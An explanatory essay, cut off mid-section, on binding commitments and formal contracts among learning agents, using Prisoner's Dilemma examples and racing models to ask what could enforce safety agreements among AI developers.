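# Formal contracts and binding commitments among learning agents, and what would enforce AI safety agreements

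## What a binding commitment does in a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Fishing fleets that empty a shared sea face such a dilemma. The parties can escape it by making a binding commitment, which changes their incentives so that keeping an agreement is better for them than breaking it. Economists have written about such commitments since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have tested them with learning software agents, which can sign contracts that automatically move reward from one agent to another.

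AI companies may now need something similar. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They argued that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. No program transfers money between these companies when one breaks a commitment.

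### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small model of a social dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a study of contracts between learning agents. Each cell shows player 1's payoff first and player 2's second, and numbers closer to zero are better.

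| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 whatever player 2 does, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperating. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, when they could have got −1 each by cooperating.

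Language models behave as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models played a game only once and could not bind each other, they defected throughout.

### Agents that learn over many steps

In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) places several such programs in a shared environment, each learning to increase its own reward. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's joint action, and a reward for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of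 a set of policies to agent $i$ is its expected reward over time,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Welfare is the sum of these values over all agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lasts a single step, welfare is −2 if both players cooperate, −3 if one does and −4 if neither does.

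Cleanup is a Markov game that MARL researchers often use. Agents earn reward by eating apples, and apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing. Selfish agents therefore all go after the apples instead of cleaning, and the apples soon run out.

Researchers look for an equilibrium to predict which policies selfish agents will settle on. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must meet the same condition from every state of the game, including states that play never reaches.

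Christoffersen and colleagues use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, to exclude empty threats. Suppose one Cleanup agent could offer to pay another for cleaning, but the other's policy is never to clean, paid or not. The first agent then has no reason to make an offer, and without an offer the second loses nothing by refusing. Neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because if an offer did arrive, the second agent would do better to take the money and clean. Anyone who drafts a penalty clause has to apply much the same test, checking whether the party that is supposed to punish a breach will still want to do so once the breach has happened.

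### Promises, commitments and contracts

Suppose the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma talk beforehand, and each says "I will cooperate." These promises don't change the payoffs in the table, so each player still gains 1 by defecting. Many people do keep promises out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but the table was already wrong for them, because it left out the guilt or loss of reputation that breaking a promise would bring.

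A commitment is anything that makes it impossible or disadvantageous to go back on a stated course. The classic account is Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose central example is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that limit won't persuade the seller, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more without a penalty. Schelling also saw that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, which is the weak point of the arrangement.

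The house buyer uses a commitment against the other side, but cooperation requires commitments that the other side can rely on. Schelling's example is the corporation's "right to be sued". Nobody would lend the company money without it, though it looks like a burden once a suit arrives. Schelling calls this kind of commitment a promise, so his use of the word implies some means of enforcement. He also sketches a game with the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players need to be bound if they move at once, but if one moves after seeing the other's choice, binding the second mover is enough.

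Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. Suppose player 1 alone accepts a fine of 1.5 for defecting. Player 1 then cooperates while player 2 still defects, leaving player 1 with −3, worse than the −2 it would have had with no commitment. A contract removes this danger because its commitments take effect only if every party accepts. Formal contracts in MARL work this way, and the defector's penalty goes to the other agent as reward.

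### Why people compare AI development to this dilemma

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies can face a social dilemma. Responsible development, in their sense, includes testing systems, studying their likely effects on society and being willing to delay or abandon a release. All of that takes time and money. If coming first is worth a lot, a company that cuts its safety work improves its own position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Once all have cut, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their products are more dangerous.

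Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. They expected those pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers and regulators can hardly judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they grant may not exist.

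Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had earlier modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

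Take the case in which no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

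and if $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, both settle at a safety level of one half, the chance of disaster is one half, and each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both kept to total safety, each would expect 1/2, so this is a social dilemma. Increasing the number of teams to five raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent, while halving the enmity $e$ between two teams reduces it to zero and makes an agreement unnecessary.

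More surprisingly, if the two teams at full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. The harm comes from knowing who is ahead, so this result doesn't count against inspecting a rival's precautions. It may be a reason to stop inspectors from revealing who is ahead.

### Whether the payoffs have this shape

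In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only some races are social dilemmas, and Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI development is one. Small changes to the payoffs give different games. In the table below, "holding back" is cooperation and "racing" is defection.

| Game | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone holdout | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
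| Stag Hunt | −1 | −1.5 | −3 | −2 |
| Deadlock | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The Stag Hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. A party with these payoffs wants to hold back if the other does. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the other holding back. Its expected payoff is $-p - 3(1-p)$ from holding back and $-1.5p - 2(1-p)$ from racing, so holding back is better when $p$ is above two thirds. Good evidence that the other side will hold back is then enough reason to hold back too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is better by 1 at every value of $p$, so trust does not help. In Deadlock, both parties would rather race together than hold back together, so a contract to hold back would bring no joint gain.

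Public statements don't settle which game the parties are in. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's view of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the fear of being the only party to pause, which has a payoff of −3 in all three games. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Taken at face value, this is a Stag Hunt preference. But a company with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would have reason to say the same thing, since saying it has little downside and might get its rivals to stop.

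The answer also depends on what counts as holding back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. His preferences look closer to Deadlock if holding back means a full stop, but they leave room for a deal if it means a slower pace. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which recruits choose the more careful company and its rivals then copy the practice. To the extent that this works, a company loses nothing overall by being careful and gains less by defecting, although Amodei accepts that there is real commercial pressure to be less careful.

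Researchers who study races between states disagree along similar lines. Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply a race would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, a game like the Stag Hunt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues (2026) use a two-state model to show that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under some conditions. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

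Much of the dispute depends on how dangerous the parties believe racing is. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a Deadlock, in which two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Unsafe play also builds up a private risk over the rounds. If the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, two players who always play safe do better over the whole game than two who never do, so the whole game is a social dilemma rather than a Deadlock.

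The prudent assumption for someone drafting an agreement is that the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that every change to payoffs or trust that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not vice versa. An agreement with penalties may be stricter than necessary, but one that relies on assurance alone fails if even one signatory prefers to race while the others wait. Neither kind helps with parties in a Deadlock, who would first have to change their minds about the risk or come under a law they did not choose.

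### What has to be in place before an agreement binds

Any fine above 1 solves the Prisoner's Dilemma in the payoff table, but a real agreement also needs someone who can tell when a party has defected. Companies invest in safety by degrees and can fall short without meaning to, so there may be no clear line between compliance and defection. Schelling's remedy is to base the agreement on something visible, as an employer pays a commission on sales because nobody can measure a salesman's effort. The penalty also has to exceed the gain from racing, which nobody knows and which could be enormous. The law has to allow the parties to sign, and Felstead doubts that US antitrust law lets competitors agree to a pause. After a breach, someone must still be willing to collect the penalty, even if they no longer gain from doing so. And the parties must not be able to escape the penalty the way Schelling's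 house seller could, by paying the third party to waive it. Agreements between rival companies, or between states with no court above them, would need someone or something to meet these conditions.

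## Writing a contract that makes cooperation the best choice

In a computer simulation, an agreement can be enforced automatically because the program running the game has access to every action and can move reward from one agent to another. Christoffersen and colleagues based their model of formal contracts on this in *Get It in Writing* and its preprint, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). They proved that selfish agents will reach the best total outcome if they have enough contracts to choose from.

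### Propose, vote, play

The model adds two steps before an ordinary Markov game. First, one agent, the proposer, picks a contract from an allowed set. Then each of the other agents accepts or vetoes it. If any agent vetoes the contract, they all play the game with its original rewards. If everyone accepts, they play the same game with changed rewards.

The main part of a contract is a rule $\theta$ that gives each agent $i$ a transfer $\theta_i(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and joint action $a$. At each step agent $i$ receives $R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$ instead of $R_i(s,a)$. A negative transfer means that the agent pays. Whatever one agent pays, others receive, so the transfers always cancel out:

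$$\sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0.$$

The contract can also include a signing transfer, which the agents pay each other once, on acceptance. It too adds up to zero.

Under a contract of this kind, agents can still take any action, including those that incur a fine. The contract creates no reward, so it can raise welfare only by changing how agents behave.

Proposing and voting are actions in a slightly larger Markov game, so agents can learn to negotiate by the same trial and error they use to learn to play.

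### A fine of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, in which mutual cooperation brings −1 each, mutual defection −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Christoffersen and colleagues add a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other player. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
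| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

A lone defector's payoff falls from 0 to −1.5, and the cooperator's rises from −3 to −1.5. If both defect, the two fines cancel. The total payoff in each cell is unchanged, but cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does.

The fine still has to be above 1, the amount a player gains by defecting. This holds even when both players defect and their fines cancel out, because a player who switched to cooperating would no longer pay a fine but would still receive the other's.

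Paying the fine to the other player, rather than to an outsider, also protects whoever keeps the agreement. With a fine of 1.5, a cooperator whose partner defects ends up only 0.5 worse off than under mutual cooperation, and a fine of 2 would remove that loss.

Working backwards shows why both players sign. If the contract is in force, both will cooperate and each get −1, whereas without it both will defect and each get −2. Player 2 therefore does better by accepting, and player 1, who can foresee this, does better by proposing.

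### How the proposer can take the whole gain

The contract raises welfare from −4 to −2, a gain of 2, which the players have so far split equally. A signing transfer can change the split. Suppose player 1 proposes the same fine but also asks player 2 to pay $x$ on signing. Player 2 would end up with $-1-x$ if it accepts and −2 if it refuses, so it gains by accepting any $x$ below 1 and is indifferent at $x = 1$. Player 1 can therefore raise $x$ to 1 and take the whole gain, finishing with 0 while player 2 finishes with −2.

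No cell of the original table holds the payoffs 0 and −2. Tewolde and colleagues point to this as a special strength of contracts, because transfers can create new divisions of the payoffs, whereas repeated play, reputation and mediators can only lead players to payoffs already in the game.

This matters most when the best outcome for the group hurts one member. For example, a factory can filter its waste or dump it into a river with a fishery downstream. Filtering gives the factory −0.9 and the fishery 1, while dumping gives the factory 1 and the fishery −1. Total welfare is 0.1 with filtering and 0 with dumping, but the factory would lose 1.9 by agreeing to filter. The fishery would gain 2, so it can pay the factory anything between 1.9 and 2 to sign. A fine for dumping then keeps the factory from taking the payment and dumping anyway.

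### Why every equilibrium maximises welfare

The main theorem covers any fully observable Markov game, meaning every agent sees the whole state. If the set of allowed contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare.

Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare that any set of policies can achieve, and let $d_j$ be what agent $j$ expects to get if the agents play without a contract. Call the proposer agent 1. The proof first puts a ceiling on what the proposer can hope for. Any other agent can veto, so none of them will settle for less than its $d_j$. The agents together cannot get more than $W^*$. At most, then, the proposer gets

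$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} d_j.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $W^*$ and $d_2$ are both −2, so the ceiling is 0. Player 1 reached it by charging 1 for signing.

A forcing contract lets the proposer reach the ceiling. The proposer picks a joint policy that achieves $W^*$ and specifies one action for each agent in each state. An agent that does anything else pays a fine, which the others share. If the fine exceeds whatever the agent could gain by deviating, everyone follows the policy. If agent $j$ would then earn $c_j$ from play, the proposer charges $j$ a signing transfer of $c_j - d_j$, which leaves $j$ with $d_j$. If $c_j$ is below $d_j$, as for the factory, the proposer pays $j$ the difference instead. The proposer keeps everything else, which brings its payoff to the ceiling.

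But an agent that gets exactly $d_j$ either way is indifferent, so it could veto. The proposer can prevent this by offering each of the others $\varepsilon$ more, which makes accepting strictly better. This works for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, so no equilibrium can leave the proposer noticeably below the ceiling. If the others vetoed when indifferent, the proposer would have no best offer, because it could always do better by halving $\varepsilon$, and there would be no equilibrium. In equilibrium, then, the others accept even though they gain nothing.

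The proposer gets the ceiling and every other agent $j$ gets at least $d_j$, so their payoffs sum to at least $W^*$. The sum cannot exceed $W^*$, so welfare is exactly $W^*$.

The proposer maximises the group's welfare out of self-interest, because it keeps everything above a fixed amount owed to the others. This also helps explain a second result in the paper, that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. A proposer with more contracts to choose from can find one that produces a larger total.

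Two details of the voting matter more in practice than in simulation. First, the amounts $d_j$ must not depend on what the proposer offers. They don't in the model, because policies depend only on the current state and the agents forget a contract once someone vetoes it. Real parties remember, so one could threaten to behave worse after a stingy offer than after a generous one. Second, with three or more agents, it helps to vote in turn. If two agents vote at the same time and each expects the other to veto, neither loses anything by vetoing, so a contract that would benefit both can fail.

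Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker but broader theorem about games that players play once. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, contracts let them reach that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as do repetition, reputation and mediators. Christoffersen and colleagues rule out the bad equilibria, but this theorem shows only that a good one exists, so parties who rely on it may still need luck or good will to reach the good outcome after signing.

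### How large the fine has to be

Christoffersen and colleagues allow rewards anywhere between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and set the fine in the forcing contract at $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This is what an agent would collect if it earned the highest possible reward at every step from now on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If rewards could never be negative, a fine just above this amount would be enough, since deviating could gain an agent at most $R_{\max}$ per step. With negative rewards, that fine is too small, because an agent that would get $-R_{\max}$ at every step by complying and $R_{\max}$ at every step by deviating gains $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from deviating.

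The factory and fishery example shows the gap. Its rewards all lie between −1 and 1, so $R_{\max}$ is 1, and the game lasts a single step, so $\gamma$ can be 0. This makes the stated fine 1. A factory that dumps and pays this fine is left with 0, which is better than the −0.9 it gets from filtering, so it signs, takes the fishery's money and dumps. The fine has to be above 1.9 to make filtering the better choice.

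Doubling the fine fixes the proof for two agents. The theorem still holds, because it requires only a rich enough set of contracts, and allowing larger fines makes the set richer. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), states the result in the same general terms.

With more than two agents, it is safer to make the fine larger still. Suppose there are $n$ agents and a deviator pays

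$$\frac{2(n-1)R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

which the other $n-1$ agents share equally. Each of them then receives $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, enough to make up for any harm the breach could do to it. An agent that simply keeps to the contract is therefore sure of getting at least what it would get if everybody kept to it. Those amounts already add up to $W^*$, so nobody can get more unless somebody else accepts less than it could secure by complying. No equilibrium after signing can fall short of the best total.

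These formulas are for a drafter who knows only the range of the game's rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the largest reward in absolute terms is 3, the formula gives a fine of 6, though anything above 1 would be enough. A drafter who knows more about what each party stands to gain can set a much smaller penalty, which matters if the parties have limited money. In the model, agents can always pay the fine, and in equilibrium they never have to because nobody deviates.

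### Contracts that look only at results

A full contract has to list transfers for every combination of state and joint action. With five agents and six actions each, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ joint actions, so even a game with only 10 states has 77,760 combinations.

The list can be much shorter if the game has detectable deviations, meaning that the next state reveals which agent departed from the agreed behaviour. The contract can then depend on the states before and after rather than on actions. It needs only one number for each pair of states, the fine, because the pair identifies the agent that owes it. Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that the contract needs at most $|S|^2$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For the game with 10 states, that is at most 100 numbers. The shortcut stops helping once there are more states than joint actions. With 10,000 states there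 would be 100 million pairs, compared with about 78 million combinations of state and action.

A contract with fewer terms is easier to write and to learn. For a real agreement, the larger benefit is that the enforcer could inspect the situation at intervals and work out from the changes whether someone broke the terms, so it would not have to watch anyone act.

In Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only while the river is clean, a dirty river shows that some agent failed to clean, but not which one. If each agent had its own stretch of river to look after, the location of the dirt would identify the agent that failed. But if a stretch sometimes becomes dirty by chance, even though its agent did everything right, dirt no longer proves a breach, and a penalty based on it will sometimes fall on an agent that kept to the contract.

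### When nobody can tell who defected

The requirement that a breach be traceable is easy to underestimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the contract can depend only on whether both players cooperated or at least one defected. Player 2 pays player 1 $t$ if both cooperated and $t'$ if at least one defected, where either number may be negative.

For player 1 to cooperate when player 2 does, $-1+t$ must be at least $0+t'$, so $t$ must exceed $t'$ by at least 1. For player 2 to cooperate when player 1 does, $-1-t$ must be at least $0-t'$, so $t'$ must exceed $t$ by at least 1. Both conditions cannot hold, so no zero-sum contract can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium here, however large the transfers. Since each player receives whatever the other pays, any rule that punishes one player for a breach rewards the other for it.

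The players could instead agree that each will pay 1.5 to an outsider if either defects. A player whose partner cooperates then gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But if the partner defects, the player owes the fine either way and gets −4.5 by cooperating and −3.5 by defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The contract has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate only if they trust the other to do the same. Another weakness is that once somebody has defected, both players would like to cancel the contract, because together they owe the outsider 3. A fine that one player owes the other avoids this problem, because the player who is owed 1.5 has no reason to give it up for less.

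Huang (2026) argues in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that whenever contracts cannot distinguish all the contingencies that matter, some welfare is lost that no realistic mechanism can recover. Huang proposes building prosocial agents, which give some weight to the welfare of others as well as their own. Experiments with language-model agents support this approach in resource allocation and in standard social dilemmas.

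In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares enough about the other's payoff will cooperate without a contract or monitoring. Suppose a player adds $w$ times the other's payoff to its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth $-1-w$ and defecting $-3w$. If the other defects, cooperating is worth $-3$ and defecting $-2-2w$. Cooperating is better in both cases when $w$ is above one half. A developer can try to train an AI agent to have such preferences. A company negotiating with its competitors has no comparable way to make them care about its interests, and it would have little need for a contract if it already trusted them to do so.

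### Who may propose, and who may stay out

The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues include a counterexample in which two agents can propose and the result fails. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with slightly different negotiation rules, shows how this can happen. Suppose both players announce at the same time how much of the gain of 2 they want, and the contract takes effect only if the two demands add up to 2 or less. If each demands the full 2, there is no contract, both defect, and each gets −2. Neither player can do better by changing only its own demand, because the contract would take effect only if that player demanded 0, which would still leave it with −2. Welfare stays at −4 although a contract that benefits both is available.

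Having only one proposer prevents this deadlock, but the result is as unequal as the split of 0 and −2 above. The theorem covers only the total, not how it is divided. Real negotiators might refuse such an offer out of resentment or to protect their reputation for the next negotiation, which would lower the total too. Tossing a coin to choose the proposer would give each player an average of −1, the same as an equal split, but one player would still end up with 0 and the other with −2. Another option is to fix the division in advance and let the proposer choose only the other terms.

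Inequality also comes from what each party would get without a contract. The most the proposer can get is $W^*$ minus what the others would get without one, so making them worse off by one unit beforehand raises that maximum by one unit. A company that expects to write the terms of a safety agreement may therefore profit from looking like a ruthless competitor until the signing. For the same reason, a party that would do well in an unrestrained race will demand more for joining an agreement to slow down.

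In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, one refusal cancels the contract for everybody, and this veto helps to keep free riders out. A three-player public goods game from Tewolde and colleagues shows how. If all three cooperate, each gets 1.5. If two cooperate, they get 1 each and the defector gets 2. If nobody cooperates, each gets 1. Suppose there were no veto, and a contract to cooperate bound whoever signed it even if others refused. Once two players had signed, the third would get 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it would stay out. Each player would hope to be the one left free. With the veto, a player who refuses gets 1, while signing brings 1.5, so all three sign.

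This works only if the others drop the contract after a refusal. In the public goods game, two players have no reason to go ahead without the third, because cooperating would earn each of them 1, the same as defecting. If the two could earn more than 1 by cooperating, the third could refuse, expecting them to go ahead without it.

### What the model takes for granted

A drafter who wants the theorem to apply outside a simulation has six assumptions to replace.

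- Transfers always happen. The simulation moves the reward as soon as the condition is met, and no agent can appeal, delay or go bankrupt. A fine of 1.5 that an enforcer collects only half the time is worth 0.75 on average, less than the 1 that a defector gains.

- Breaches are visible, and it is clear who committed them. Seeing that something has gone wrong is not enough if the penalty has to fall on one party and benefit the others.

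- Penalties are larger than anything a party could gain by deviating, and the party can afford to pay them.

- Everyone whose actions matter is at the table. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, studies what happens when a principal can sign a contract with one agent but not with an outsider whose behaviour also matters. What the agent will do depends on what it expects of the outsider, and the reverse, so several outcomes are possible under the same contract. If the principal insists on terms that lead to a single predictable outcome, the best it can do is to give the agent weaker incentives. Making the contract public can even leave the principal worse off than a private one would. A pause between a few AI developers would face this difficulty if another developer stayed outside it.

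- The contract is lawful. Welfare in the model is the sum of the agents' rewards, so the theorem applies equally well to two sellers who sign a contract to keep prices high. Their total goes up, and their customers, who are not agents in the game, pay for it. Competition law exists largely to prevent such contracts, and a safety agreement between competitors may look similar to a court.

- Nobody rewrites the contract later. The agents vote once, before play begins. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* analyses parties who renegotiate in every period. They choose strict terms for the future, because the prospect of them strengthens incentives, and milder terms for the present, because those are more pleasant to live under. When the future arrives they renegotiate again, so the strict terms keep moving ahead of them. Intense monitoring is one of the terms that such parties routinely soften,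 and a safety agreement would probably depend on monitoring more than on anything else.

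## Choosing between contracts, gifts, mediators and conditional promises

A formal contract needs an enforcer that can see who defected and move money between the parties. Without such an enforcer, the parties can look for a commitment device with weaker or different enforcement requirements. The comparison below uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, in which mutual cooperation gives each party −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3.

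### Gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020) studied gifting, in which an agent can give some of its reward to another agent at any step. Suppose player 2 plans to give player 1 a gift of 1.5 for cooperating. Player 1 would cooperate if it could count on the gift. But by the time the gift is due, player 1 has already acted, so player 2 would lose 1.5 and gain nothing by giving it. A selfish player 2 keeps the reward, player 1 expects this, and both defect. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that such gifts do not change how agents behave in the Nash equilibria of any game played once.

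Gifts may still help learners reach a good equilibrium that the game already has. In the Stag Hunt, Wang and colleagues calculated that gifting enlarges the range of starting behaviours from which learners end up hunting the stag together, and their experiments with trained agents supported this. The benefit depends on how risky the game is, and Christoffersen and colleagues saw no improvement from gifting in their own Stag Hunt. Gifting needs only a way to transfer reward, but it doesn't help parties who would defect even if they trusted each other.

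### Contracts that bind actions

Hughes and others (2020) let agents commit to actions instead of payments, which is enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 by signing "we both cooperate" and −2 by refusing, so both sign, and the enforcer then prevents them from defecting.

Such contracts are limited because, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, an agent signs one only if the agreed actions raise its own reward. No agent in Cleanup will sign a contract to clean the river, because the cleaner gives up time for eating apples and gets nothing in return. A rota might solve this if the contract could cover many steps. It would not help with the factory and the fishery, because there is only one factory and it always loses by filtering its waste.

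Action contracts are also harder to write because someone has to specify which movements count as cleaning the river. A contract over rewards can instead set a payment for each piece of waste removed and leave the agent to work out how to remove it. Action contracts also need an enforcer that can control what the parties do, which takes more power than collecting a fine.

### Side payments that nobody has to accept

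*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who can make binding promises before a game, of the form "if you do this, I will pay you that". A promise is binding even if the other players don't agree to it. The model assumes that a court can observe the actions and enforce the payments.

If each player promises the other 1.5 for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as under the formal contract with a fine of 1.5. But each player sets its own promise and gains by lowering it. If player 2 has promised 1.5, player 1 can promise 1.1, which is still enough to make player 2 cooperate, and finish with −0.6 instead of −1. Player 2 can do the same. The promises are stable only when both equal exactly 1. Both players are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

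With other payoffs, mutual cooperation fails altogether. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −1 for its partner. Mutual cooperation is worth 4 in total, so at least one player, say player 1, gets 2 or less from it after any payments. Player 1 can refuse all payments from player 2 and promise player 2 a payment of 1.5 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates while player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 2.5, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

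Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie for the general claim that unilateral side payments cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but whether this holds depends on the payoffs. In the game with −1 and −2, player 2 would want at least 1 to cooperate while player 1 defects, which would leave player 1 with at most −1, no better than under mutual cooperation. Player 1 does better with such a payment than under mutual cooperation if the total with one defector is more than halfway from the total under mutual defection to the total under mutual cooperation. A race in which the leader captures most of the value could have such payoffs. The leader would then do better by paying its rivals to hold back while it raced on than by slowing down with them.

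Jackson and Wilkie attribute the failure to each player using its promises to change the game to its own advantage. This can even lead to a bad outcome in a game that would have gone well without promises. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give the example of two drivers heading towards each other. The best total is 3, when player 1 swerves and gets 1 while player 2 goes straight and gets 2. Player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if this happens. Player 1 would then lose heavily by swerving if player 2 went straight, so player 1 is certain to go straight, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0, which lowers the total to 2.

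Yamada fixes the problem by making all payments lapse unless every player accepts them. Each player also commits in advance to accept only the agreed set of payments. If player 1 tries the bribe, all the payments are void and both players defect. Without the advance commitment, player 2 would be tempted to accept the bribe, because 0.5 is better than 0.

Geffner and colleagues limit the size of binding promises because they doubt that players could usually cancel each other's. In each round, players can add promises only up to a small cap. The talks continue only if everyone agrees; otherwise, the promises made so far stand and the game begins. In Yamada's game, the bribe has to exceed 1 to work. With a cap of 0.5 per round, player 1's first instalment would be too small, and player 2 would respond by ending the talks and defecting.

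They prove that the procedure can reach any division of the best total that makes everyone better off than in some equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs. If the cap is small enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces that division. They liken the procedure to disarmament talks, in which each side reduces its arsenal in steps too small for the other to exploit. But halving the cap roughly doubles the number of rounds their method needs.

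### Sharing a fixed part of the reward

Payments can depend on what agents earn rather than on which actions they take. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents who agree once, before play, to give each other a fixed proportion of their earnings, and calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperation the best choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let each player pass on a share $g$ of its payoff, losses included. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets $-1$ by cooperating and $-3g$ by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets $-3(1-g)$ by cooperating and $-2$ by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases when

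$$g \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

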